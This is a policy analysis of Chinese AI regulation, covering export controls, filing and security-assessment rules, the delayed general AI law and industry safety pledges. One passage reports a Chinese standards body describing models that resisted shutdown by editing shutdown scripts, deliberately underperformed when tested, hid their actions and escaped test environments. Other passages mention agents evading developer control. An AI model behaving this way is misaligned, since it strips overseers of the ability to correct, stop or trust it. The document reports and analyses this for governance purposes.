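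Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, is an example of what officials want to prevent. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's investment security office, part of the NDRC, banned the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus confirmed the deal was off. 荣智慧 says the case pushed the government to turn such interventions into standing rules. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

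Releasing free models is compatible with this motive. Publishing the weights gives a lot away, but it doesn't reveal the training data or the methods that produced them, so a rival can run and adapt Kimi K3 without learning how to build the next model.

Leverage would mean granting or refusing access according to how a country behaves. One clear sign of this in the draft is its promise of easier treatment for exports that WAICO members need for joint projects, which gives membership a value it otherwise lacks. 荣智慧 calls the control list a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is showing that it can cut off access without doing so. The ministry denies that it is targeting any country. Quick approvals for DeepSeek and MiniMax do not rule out a plan to use leverage, because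 a supplier that hopes to use other countries' dependence later has good reason to be generous now.

Protecting know-how explains more of the draft rule than safety or leverage does. Safety accounts for a few entries, and officials could use the rule for leverage at any time. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would be a better test of Beijing's motives. Published weights reach every country at once, so Beijing could favour friendly governments only by keeping the model closed. If it did, giving access to people who defend computer networks in any country would suggest that safety was the motive, while giving access to friendly governments for any purpose would suggest leverage.

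Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing stop open releases, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model had helped someone design a pathogen, would be more likely to stop them. Webster expects that the cyber disaster could bring China the kind of blame it received over Covid. As more of the world uses Chinese models, Beijing has more to lose from such an accident, but it would also give up more influence by restricting releases to prevent one. Even after an accident, officials might only require better safeguards and let the releases continue.

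They could attach such a requirement to the export licence without waiting for a new law. The registration form mainly covers who the two parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The ministry's summary of the form mentions no safety tests.

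## The AI rules China already enforces

The new export controls are still a draft, but Chinese developers have worked under other binding AI rules since 2022. Although China has no general AI law, it is illegal for a company to open its own chatbot to the Chinese public without registering it, and regulators can shut the service down.

Regulators have mostly written these rules one technology at a time. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), an overview for privacy professionals, covers the rules up to the amended Cybersecurity Law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the two sets of rules that followed in April 2026.

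| Instrument | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Tell users about the algorithm, let them opt out, don't set prices by personal traits, file influential algorithms with the CAC |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) | January 2023 | Register users, review algorithms, label synthetic content |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data, control content, assess security and file the model |
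| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Attach visible and hidden labels |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Support and supervise AI (a duty of the state) |
| Ethics review measures | Issued 2 April 2026 | Review projects before they proceed |
| Rules on human-like companion services | 15 July 2026 | Protect minors, step in when a user is in danger |

### From training to public launch

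If a company trains its own chatbot and only its staff use it, the generative AI measures don't apply. Before launching the chatbot to the public, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the CAC if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include nearly every general chatbot.

A competitor that builds its app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to the agency's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The Chengdu start-up can't just register, because it trained the model itself. It must also file its algorithm separately under the 2022 provisions.

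Developers carry out the security assessment using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and grew out of TC260's February 2024 document. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies commonly use as a reference for compliance, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in China*. A start-up that didn't follow the standard would have to persuade the CAC that its own method was as good.

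The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", from calls to overthrow the state to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 are harm to people's rights or health, answers too unreliable for the service's purpose, and commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement. The start-up builds three banks of test questions, draws samples from them and counts the model's failures. It also samples the model's training data. The pass marks date from the 2024 document.

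| What the developer tests | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
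| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model can therefore pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and answers 15 of 300 questions it should refuse. The last test limits excessive censorship. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

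These pass marks are tolerable for offensive content, where one bad answer usually does little damage, but they would be far too loose for biological weapons. If a model answers 5% of dangerous questions and each attempt is independent, someone who asks in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

The start-up sends its assessment to the CAC office in its province, along with its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national CAC, which makes the decision. Officials also question the model themselves.

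Once the service is live, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. It must also label what the model produces. Chatbot text, synthetic voices and swapped faces need visible labels. A hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the provider and carries a reference number for the content. If the user posts the material on social media, the platform must warn viewers when it detects or suspects that AI made it.

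If the start-up breaks the generative AI measures, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the problem or suspend the service. The measures rely mainly on China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws for fines. The top fine in the amended Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, or about 1.5 million dollars. A company that breaks the labelling rules can also lose its business permit, and severe cases can lead to prosecution. A large developer could easily pay the fine, so a month's suspension of its service is a much greater threat.

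### What the CAC has approved and punished

The number of filings has risen quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) gives the figures for the end of 2024, and its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for the end of 2025.

| Date | Services filed with the national CAC | Apps registered with local offices |
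|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The national CAC completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These totals leave out rejected and abandoned applications, so they can't show how hard the review is to pass. In September and October the CAC completed 133 filings, more than two a day. At that pace officials can read documents and sample a model's answers, but they can hardly run the long expert tests that would reveal whether the model can help with a cyber attack.

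Regulators punish companies in campaigns and in individual cases. The 2025 campaign that removed more than 3,500 AI products was one of several. IAPP reports that these campaigns mainly targeted unfiled models and algorithms, misinformation, misuse of personal data, and weak protection against cyber attacks and leaks. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that in late 2025 the CAC was also pursuing people who used AI to impersonate others.

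Labelling became a priority in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names it as one of the main reasons enforcement intensified. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both apps belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so the CAC is willing to act against one of the country's largest AI developers.

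The cases in these reports concern familiar online harms. None involves a developer failing to test for severe risks, which is unsurprising because no rule clearly requires such tests.

### Companions and agents

The rules on AI companions are the most detailed of the new ones. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026 for services that provide "continuous emotional interaction". They ban virtual partners and family members for minors, and require a parent's consent for users under 14. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must take steps to help and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

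The agencies softened other parts after industry and the public had seen a draft. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final version leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. It also drops a requirement that a human take over the conversation in an emergency, which would have been hard for a service with millions of users.

According to a commentary from the University of Cologne, the safeguards against addiction require a provider to remind users of the time spent once they reach two hours of continuous use, and forbid it from keeping a conversation going to stop someone from leaving. Providers must also carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

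China has no comparable binding rule for AI agents. IAPP noted in November 2025 that no specific law covered them, though the filing and content rules apply to agents that serve the public. Since then TC260 has published a report on agents that identifies 11 threats, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It proposes eight new standards, six of them as priorities for the next year or two. In September ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reported that the government was turning its principles into rules for agents, including one that users should keep the power to decide what an agent does. TC260's documents on agents are still research and guidance.

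### What the duties leave out

The rules are most demanding on political content. Services must file if they can influence opinion or mobilise people, and political content is the first of the standard's five groups of risks. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six major AI risks in the CAC's journal and also put the threat to political, institutional and ideological security first (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

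China's rules also give consumers substantial protection. Those on price discrimination, opt-outs, labels, personal data and children would be familiar to a European regulator, and users can see some of them working on their phones. The rules protect people from companies much more than from the state.

China's generative AI standards largely omit severe risks. The first draft of the national standard dropped advice about them, and the final version did not restore it. AI Safety in China found that the finished standards kept the drafts' focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. A developer can therefore pass the official assessment without testing how its model answers questions about culturing a dangerous virus.

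The amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute for the first time, but it doesn't fill this gap. Its new Article 20 requires the state to "improve AI ethics norms, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision", and promises state support for research, training data and computing power. AI Safety in China calls the change mainly a policy signal, which creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't directly address risks such as AI-assisted cyber attacks. Ministries could still cite the article as a statutory basis if they later write obligations for developers.

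A second gap is that the generative AI measures exempt research, development and internal use. This seems sensible for a steel company that uses a model to plan repairs. But it also allows a frontier developer to train a model that is very good at hacking, give hundreds of employees access to it and let it run as an agent on the company's own servers without filing it with the CAC. Someone could steal the model, or it could escape its developer's control, before any check at public launch.

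The measures regulate services, so they may not cover a company that only publishes the weights of an open model. DeepSeek and Alibaba have to file anyway because they also run chatbots for the Chinese public. But the assessment only covers how the chatbot answers, so it doesn't test what someone could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

Of these rules, the ethics review measures regulate research most directly. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued the final version on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they proceed, though they may pay an outside centre to do the review. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre may not carry out both reviews.

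CMS lists three kinds of work that especially concern the ethics rules:

- Systems that combine people and AI and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health.
- Models that can mobilise the public or guide its thinking.
- Highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that put safety or health at risk.

A frontier language model would probably belong to the second group because it could influence opinion, not because it could help with an attack. The third group comes closer to covering loss of control, but it depends on the developer's intended use, and a model can be dangerous in uses that nobody planned. A conscientious committee could still ask about biological weapons or escape from supervision. State institutes are only now planning standards for how committees should assess risk, so for now much depends on who sits on each committee.

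Chinese officials know how to base a rule on a model's capabilities or training compute. The October export draft, for example, sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The domestic rules instead use influence on public opinion and number of users, so a modest companion app with 100,000 monthly users needs a security assessment, while a far more powerful model used only internally does not.

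### What officials say about severe risks

The voluntary guidance goes much further than the binding rules. TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee worked under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's data and technology centre.

In the framework, TC260 describes AI behaviour that few governments discuss so plainly. Some models have refused to stop when users told them to, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so they could finish a task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did badly, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that such behaviour could make safety limits fail and let a model avoid human intervention.

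The committee also describes agents that form the intention to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task. It calls for research into common guidelines for "catastrophic risks" and adds appendices on how to grade risks and manage agents. On open models, it notes that users can remove the safeguards and that a developer can't repair every copy. TC260 defines safety broadly enough to count foreign export controls as a risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

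AI Safety in China reported on 10 September, four days before the framework came out, that the CAC had raised similar concerns about both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The CAC had earlier published a commentary on version 2.0 of the framework by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to China Daily, Wang believes the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control and protecting, among other things, humanity's long-term survival.

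Some of this language comes from Xi. In a July speech, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, compiled the memo to show that Beijing is open to cooperation. TC260 repeats Xi's four measures in the framework's principle on loss of control, so officials who want stricter rules can cite him.

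Not every state body treats the matter as urgent. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, accepted in a 2025 report that AGI could lead to loss of control. But AI Safety in China notes that CAICT gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon. The government's arms control white paper from the same period warned that AI could add to the dangers of chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but did not mention AI and biological weapons. *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, a September 2026 AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, says the hacking ability of the latest models is now changing minds in Beijing. Cyber attacks may well affect policy sooner than loss of control does, since they threaten the state in a way its security services already understand.

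### How guidance becomes enforceable

The labelling rules show that Chinese guidance can become binding fairly quickly. The deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 contained a general duty to label, and later that year a watermarking standard gave companies technical instructions. In 2024 the CAC drafted a regulation that built on this standard and, as AI Safety in China reported, added duties for the platforms that distribute content. The final measures took effect in September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. In 2026, about three years after the deep synthesis provisions, the CAC punished ByteDance's apps.

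Guidance on severe risks, by contrast, is voluntary. TC260 has published three yearly editions of its framework, but no binding rule has followed. In September 2025 it also issued voluntary guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, which include a scheme for grading incidents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and uses the yearly framework to keep its influence. The CAC still writes binding rules when a harm is visible and affects many people, as it did with the companion and labelling rules.

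The difference is probably partly practical, since anyone can check a video for a label, while tests for severe risks need skilled staff and an agreed method. Chinese institutions are now building such tests. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power, but by early 2025 an update covered only hallucination, according to the newsletter ChinAI. AI Safety in China reports that a new version in February 2026 tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In May more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety group, which discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

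The quickest way to make rules on severe risks enforceable would be to extend Ng's idea of a biological weapons question to all such risks and add them to the 31 risks in the generative AI standard, with much stricter pass marks. The CAC could then expect the test results in every new filing, much as it does for political content, without waiting for the legislature. This would still not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. To cover those, regulators would have to narrow the exemption in the generative AI measures or add tests for severe risks to the ethics reviews.

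## Why China has no general AI law yet

A general AI law would have to pass the legislature, unlike new tests in the CAC's filing system. The government has been preparing a law since 2023, but it has not published a bill or set a date.

### The record since 2023

| When | Who | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council work plans | Preparing a draft AI Law for the NPC Standing Committee |
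| 2024 | NPC Standing Committee work plan | AI legislation as a backup project |
| 2025 | State Council work plan | "Advance legislation for the sound development of AI" |
| 2025 | NPC Standing Committee work plan | Prompt research and drafting by the departments, review "as appropriate" |
| May 2026 | State Council work plan | Faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation |
| May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee work plan | Almost the same wording as in 2025 |
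| 31 July 2026 | NDRC spokesman | Faster work on the AI Law |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC deputy department head | Faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law |

The legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), was more cautious than the cabinet, the State Council, from the start. Its five-year legislative plan lists AI only as a research project, a category for subjects that need more study. *January 2024*, an issue of a newsletter on the NPC (Changhao, 2024), reports that State Council agencies spent 2023 on preliminary research into issues such as privacy and liability for harm. An NPC committee wanted the law in an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

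A year later, the same committee disclosed that the science ministry was leading the work and had drawn up a "framework draft" (Changhao 2025, *February 2025*). Nobody has published the draft, and it could be anything from a list of chapter headings to a nearly complete bill. The committee reports for 2025 contained no meaningful update on the law (Changhao, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

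In 2025 the State Council dropped the draft AI Law from its annual legislative plan and promised only to advance "legislation", which could mean one law, several laws or a set of lower-level rules. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) translates Zhang Linghan's defence of the change. Zhang, a law professor in Beijing, denied that AI legislation had become less urgent, and pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law and the revision of the Company Law had also dropped out of some annual plans before passing. Those two cases don't show that the AI Law will pass too, and Zhang, who led one of the unofficial drafts, has a personal reason to be hopeful.

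Some official wording on AI legislation grew stronger in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on it, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The NPC Standing Committee promised that month to "strengthen research" on it, as China Daily reported in *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026), which was similar to its promise a year earlier to "intensify research". The committee made a firmer commitment on cross-border corruption in the same 2026 report. It said it would make a law against it, and it had passed one by early November.

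In April Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the NPC's Legislative Affairs Commission, published an article on how China should legislate. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes the article's new priorities, but the argument otherwise continues one Wang made in a 2024 speech. A division chief is a middle-ranking official, so the article suggests how the NPC's staff are thinking but doesn't commit the leadership to anything.

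The 2026 work plans of the State Council and the National People's Congress (NPC) came out on 11 May. The State Council's plan now calls for comprehensive AI legislation, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported. The NPC's plan has hardly changed. Departments are still to do research and drafting, with review "as appropriate", according to a Legal Daily (法治日报) interview that quotes both plans, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026). The State Council's agencies are writing the bill and the NPC Standing Committee would review it, so the State Council's new wording is a fairly good sign that someone is working on a law, but it gives little indication of when lawmakers will see it.

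At a press conference on 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI Law, using the title that had disappeared from the plan in 2025. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that he also wanted China to offer a model of AI governance with Chinese characteristics. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

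On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, speaking for the NDRC, promised both the basic law and faster legislation on data, compute, algorithms and important uses of AI, 财新网 reports. The narrower laws could therefore arrive first.

Some foreign observers expect a law in 2027. A translator's blog post, *PRC National People’s Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (Cowhig, 2026), gives that year for the debate on a draft but cites no official source. A firmer date is 2028, when the current NPC's term ends. The next NPC will write a new five-year legislative plan, which may or may not give AI a higher place.

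### What the scholars have drafted

Legal scholars have written their own drafts. None has official standing, though foreigners can easily think otherwise. The best-known draft in English, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has the title of a real statute, and the introduction to the translation calls it a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law". Seven experts wrote it and posted it on WeChat in March 2024. One of them works at CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, so officials have surely read it, but they have not adopted it.

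The 2024 draft has 18 consecutive articles on promoting the industry before those on users' rights. The state would plan and share out compute, open up public data, favour safe and reliable AI in its own purchases and give tax credits. Developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission or payment if the new use differed from the work's original purpose and did not unreasonably harm the owner. They would have to name the source.

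The draft would require providers to tell users about a product's "licensing or public filing information", which implies that some AI products would need a licence and others only a filing. Developers and providers would have to assess safety risks and set up human supervision. People seriously affected by a decision made only by AI could reject it and ask for a new decision involving a human.

The draft provides for one emergency, in which provincial authorities could hand a computing centre in serious trouble to another operator. This power is meant to keep the computers running, so it is nearly the opposite of a power to halt a dangerous training run.

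Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, has proposed such a power. Zhou leads the group behind the Model Law, another of the scholars' drafts, now in version 4.0. In an essay described by AI Safety in China, Zhou warns that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival and wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. But Zhou treats this "safety valve" as a step to take after a general law has passed. A legislature that followed this order could pass the law and never add the suspension power.

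Zhejiang University released version 2.0 of its draft on 7 November 2026, with new rules for AI agents. In an example from Cowhig's translation of a news report, an agent asked only to compare prices at two restaurants may not place an order or pay. The user must be able to set the agent's task, its powers and how long those powers last, and can suspend or withdraw them. The agent may not widen its own authority by reinterpreting the task or by calling on other tools.

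That last rule addresses small-scale loss of control. An agent that breaks out of a test environment to improve its score has also widened its own authority to finish a task. But the Zhejiang rule relies on the user to notice and stop the agent, and a private user could do little to stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

All these groups want the law to settle who pays when AI causes harm. The 2024 draft describes situations in which developers, providers or users would be liable for misuse, and encourages them to buy insurance. Zhejiang's scholars ask whether a user should automatically bear the cost when an agent orders the wrong meal. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful with ordinary products, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could be many times what any developer or insurer could pay.

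Nanjing University also has a draft, now at version 1.1, which it calls a Basic AI Law. The NDRC used almost the same term in November. A basic law would set principles and divide up responsibilities, leaving the detail to later rules. That would make it easier to pass, but it also means China could pass a general AI law that hardly changed what a frontier developer has to do.

### Why the law is late

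Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Beijing puts growth first, which fits the events of 2025 well but not those of 2026. If growth comes first, the law should stall when the economy is weak and move when it recovers. The State Council dropped the law from its plan in 2025, while the economy was weak. But in 2026 Jiang promised to speed up the law at the same press conference where another NDRC official said the economy still faced difficulties.

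China's priority on growth explains little about why it has no general AI law, because such a law need not slow growth. The 2024 scholars' draft is largely industrial policy, and officials who wanted only growth could have passed something like it years ago. China was already considering a Private Economy Promotion Law in early 2025. The priority on growth does explain a good deal about what an AI law would contain.

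Competition with America, a popular explanation abroad, does not fit the timing. If fear of losing a race were holding Beijing back, it should have become less reluctant to legislate as the gap closed. Instead, the State Council first listed the law in 2023, soon after ChatGPT exposed the gap, and dropped it in 2025, soon after DeepSeek narrowed it. Rivalry can also be a reason to legislate. Zhou argues that China needs a law to gain influence over global rules, and Jiang's hope for a Chinese model of governance suggests that the NDRC sees this benefit too. Although neither point explains the timing, Geopolitechs is probably right that rivalry has always influenced the debate and that China is unlikely to copy the European Union's AI Act.

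Chinese legal experts mostly say that officials prefer rules they can change quickly. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the same academy as Zhou, told Legal Daily that China starts with "small, fast and nimble" rules for urgent problems and will write a unified law when the time is right. Zhi argues that a general law written too early would try to cover everything and end up as empty principles. This explanation fits the record much more closely. The CAC and its partners have issued a new set of binding rules almost every year since 2022, while the general law has stayed in preparation.

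Yet a statute doesn't have to be rigid. The NPC can state a duty in a sentence and leave ministries to fill in and revise the details, as it often does. Zhi also wants algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment moved from ministry rules into higher-level law to give them more authority. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a shortened English version of the interview, lists this change among the priorities for the next three to five years. So a preference for flexible rules explains why ministry rules came first, but not why officials still haven't written a short statute above them after several years' practice.

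A dispute between agencies could explain that. Ministries can sign a joint rule on AI companions without deciding which of them is in charge of AI, but a general law would probably have to name a lead regulator. If agencies were competing for that role, we would expect several of them to speak for the law, and a draft to disappear from view once it had to circulate among the ministries. Both have happened. The science ministry was leading the drafting in 2024. Since then, the public promises have come from the Justice Ministry and the NDRC. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reports one made in May by a vice minister of justice. Meanwhile, the CAC writes most of the rules that companies follow. Zhou complains of poor coordination and unclear authority in the present system.

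This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Nobody has reported a dispute over the bill, and the same silence would be expected if it were just a slow, low-priority project. Many agencies can also work on a law together, as in May 2024, when an NPC committee formed a team with 18 other agencies to draft a Digital Economy Promotion Law. If turf disputes between agencies were the main obstacle to an AI law, the leadership could presumably have set up a similar team.

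The remaining explanation is that the technology is still changing. Zhi says that a general law must wait until officials understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work in practice. Local legislatures are helping them learn this. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine 瞭望 (Liaowang), describes at least eight provinces and cities with AI laws in progress, after Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first two local AI laws in 2022. The new laws all aim to promote the industry, but they contain more rules than the first two. Several classify AI by the risk of its use. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow trials of uncertain technologies within set limits, and Hangzhou would stop employers from using AI as a pretext for unfair dismissals.

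The people Liaowang interviewed want the national law to settle questions that localities can't, such as liability, citizens' rights and the ownership of training data. Severe risks get little attention, though the magazine mentions recent reports of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training and says they make it more urgent to keep AI under human control. Its main example of a response is a draft in Jiangsu that would entitle people to an explanation when an algorithm affects them in fields such as medicine or finance. That right would help someone refused a loan, but it would not stop an agent from evading its developer.

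This explanation can justify any delay, because AI will keep changing and Zhi offers no test for when officials will understand it well enough. It also fits poorly with 2026, when agents made the technology less settled and the government promised to go faster. Zhou rejects the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later, because the risks are too large to learn about through accidents. But Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether a general law is needed now.

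China's treatment of drones helps show which of these explanations is right. Officials call the business of drones and other low-flying aircraft the "low-altitude economy", and they want it to grow quickly. When NPC delegates proposed a law to promote it in 2025, regulators answered that the industry was still in transition and that no other country had mature experience to learn from. They preferred to meet urgent needs with lower-level rules. In both March and May 2026, the Justice Ministry promised faster work on AI and the low-altitude economy together.

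Fear of falling behind America can't explain China's delay in passing a general drone law, because China already leads the world in civilian drones. Nor can anything peculiar to frontier AI models, such as the risk that they escape human control. The similarity between the drone and AI delays suggests that much of the delay over AI comes from how the Chinese government handles a young industry it wants to grow. It tries local laws and narrow rules first and leaves the general statute for later. A dispute over who should lead may well have added to the delay, but the evidence for such a dispute is weaker.

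### What a shock can do

China can legislate quickly because the Party controls the legislature and faces no opposition party there. The Party also cares a great deal about control. This suggests that the law is late because nothing has frightened the leadership enough, and one serious accident could change that within weeks.

The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law gives this view some support. Lawmakers first reviewed the amendment in September 2025, as Singh reported, and approved it only a month later, according to China Services Info's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*. But the article gives duties to the state and places no burden on developers, so there was little to argue about.

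The gene-editing case is a better test because it began with a real shock. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty of their own. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for the older offence of practising medicine illegally. In May 2020 the NPC included a general limit on research with human genes and embryos in the new Civil Code. In December 2020 the Standing Committee made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

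This case closely parallels AI in one way, because China already had voluntary guidance that described the danger well. It added penalties only after a scandal, and the criminal clause came 25 months after the announcement. That is quick for a statute and faster than the AI Law has moved, but developers release several generations of frontier models in that time.

Gene editing was also easier to legislate on than AI. Hardly anyone in China was making money from gene-edited babies, and the new crime covered one well-defined act. A law on severe risks from AI would affect some of the country's most valuable companies, and it would have to define a dangerous model before anyone had used one to do harm. The gene-editing case therefore supports only part of the claim. A shock can turn guidance into law in China, but the law is likely to be narrow, and the legislature may take a couple of years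 to pass it.

Ministries can act faster than the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rule on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version three months later. After a serious AI accident, the first binding response would probably be a CAC rule or an order to particular companies. A statute would probably follow if the leadership wanted heavier penalties.

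### When Beijing would bind developers

Whether an accident leads to new rules can depend on what kind it is. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, which is Webster's example, would be public and would embarrass the government abroad. Officials might never learn of a near miss on a developer's own servers, since the generative AI measures exempt internal use. The near miss could be more alarming because of what it revealed about loss of control, yet lead to no new rule.

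Regulators also could not have required a test for deception or loss of control in 2023, because no Chinese institution had an accepted one. CAICT and TC260 are now working on such tests, and each one they finish makes a binding duty easier to write. A duty limited to the few frontier companies would also meet less local resistance than a broader one.

Instructions from China's top leaders could prompt a general law without an accident. At the NDRC's July press conference, Jiang repeated Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But Jiang also discussed AI's effects on the economy and employment, and the Hong Kong paper 信報 put jobs in its headline. Mass unemployment is a more familiar danger to a planning agency than a model that evades its developer's control. Concern about jobs might therefore lead to a general law, and that law could contain little about severe risks.

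Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are consistent with this. They cover the supply of data and compute, stronger legal backing for filing and assessment, liability, and China's part in global governance. A statute based on them would give regulators firmer authority, which they could later use to require tests for biological weapons or loss of control, but it would not oblige them to do so.

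The work plans for 2027 will be the next evidence of whether China is moving toward a general AI law, and they should appear in the spring if the NPC keeps to this year's timetable. If the Standing Committee lists an AI bill for a first reading instead of for review "as appropriate", that will be a first step toward keeping the promises of 2026. Once a draft is published, foreign readers can check whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, and whether it gives anyone the power to stop a training run.

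## How Chinese developers handle severe risks

Until lawmakers or regulators act, Chinese developers mostly decide for themselves whether to test a model for severe risks and what to do about the results. Graylin, reporting from Shanghai for Asia Society in July 2026, found that the leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules rather than a research priority, and that they worry little about loss of control. Several blamed American chip limits, arguing that a company short of compute will test less thoroughly. They may be right, though they also want the limits lifted.

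### What the companies have promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists six pledges:

- Give resources to dedicated safety teams.
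- Test models rigorously, for example by red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).
- Strengthen data security.
- Secure the software and hardware that AI runs on.
- Be more transparent and allow outside oversight.
- Advance research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots.

None of these pledges sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. A company could keep all six, discover that its model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, apply whatever fix it thought adequate and release the model. The commitments AI companies made at the May 2024 summit in Seoul put more emphasis on defining such levels, but only three Chinese companies signed them.

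CAICT asked the 17 companies to report on their safety teams and test data by March 2025, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples. Companies faced no penalty for not answering. According to ChinAI, CAICT also invited companies in 2026 to register their models for safety tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

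### Yellow lines and red lines

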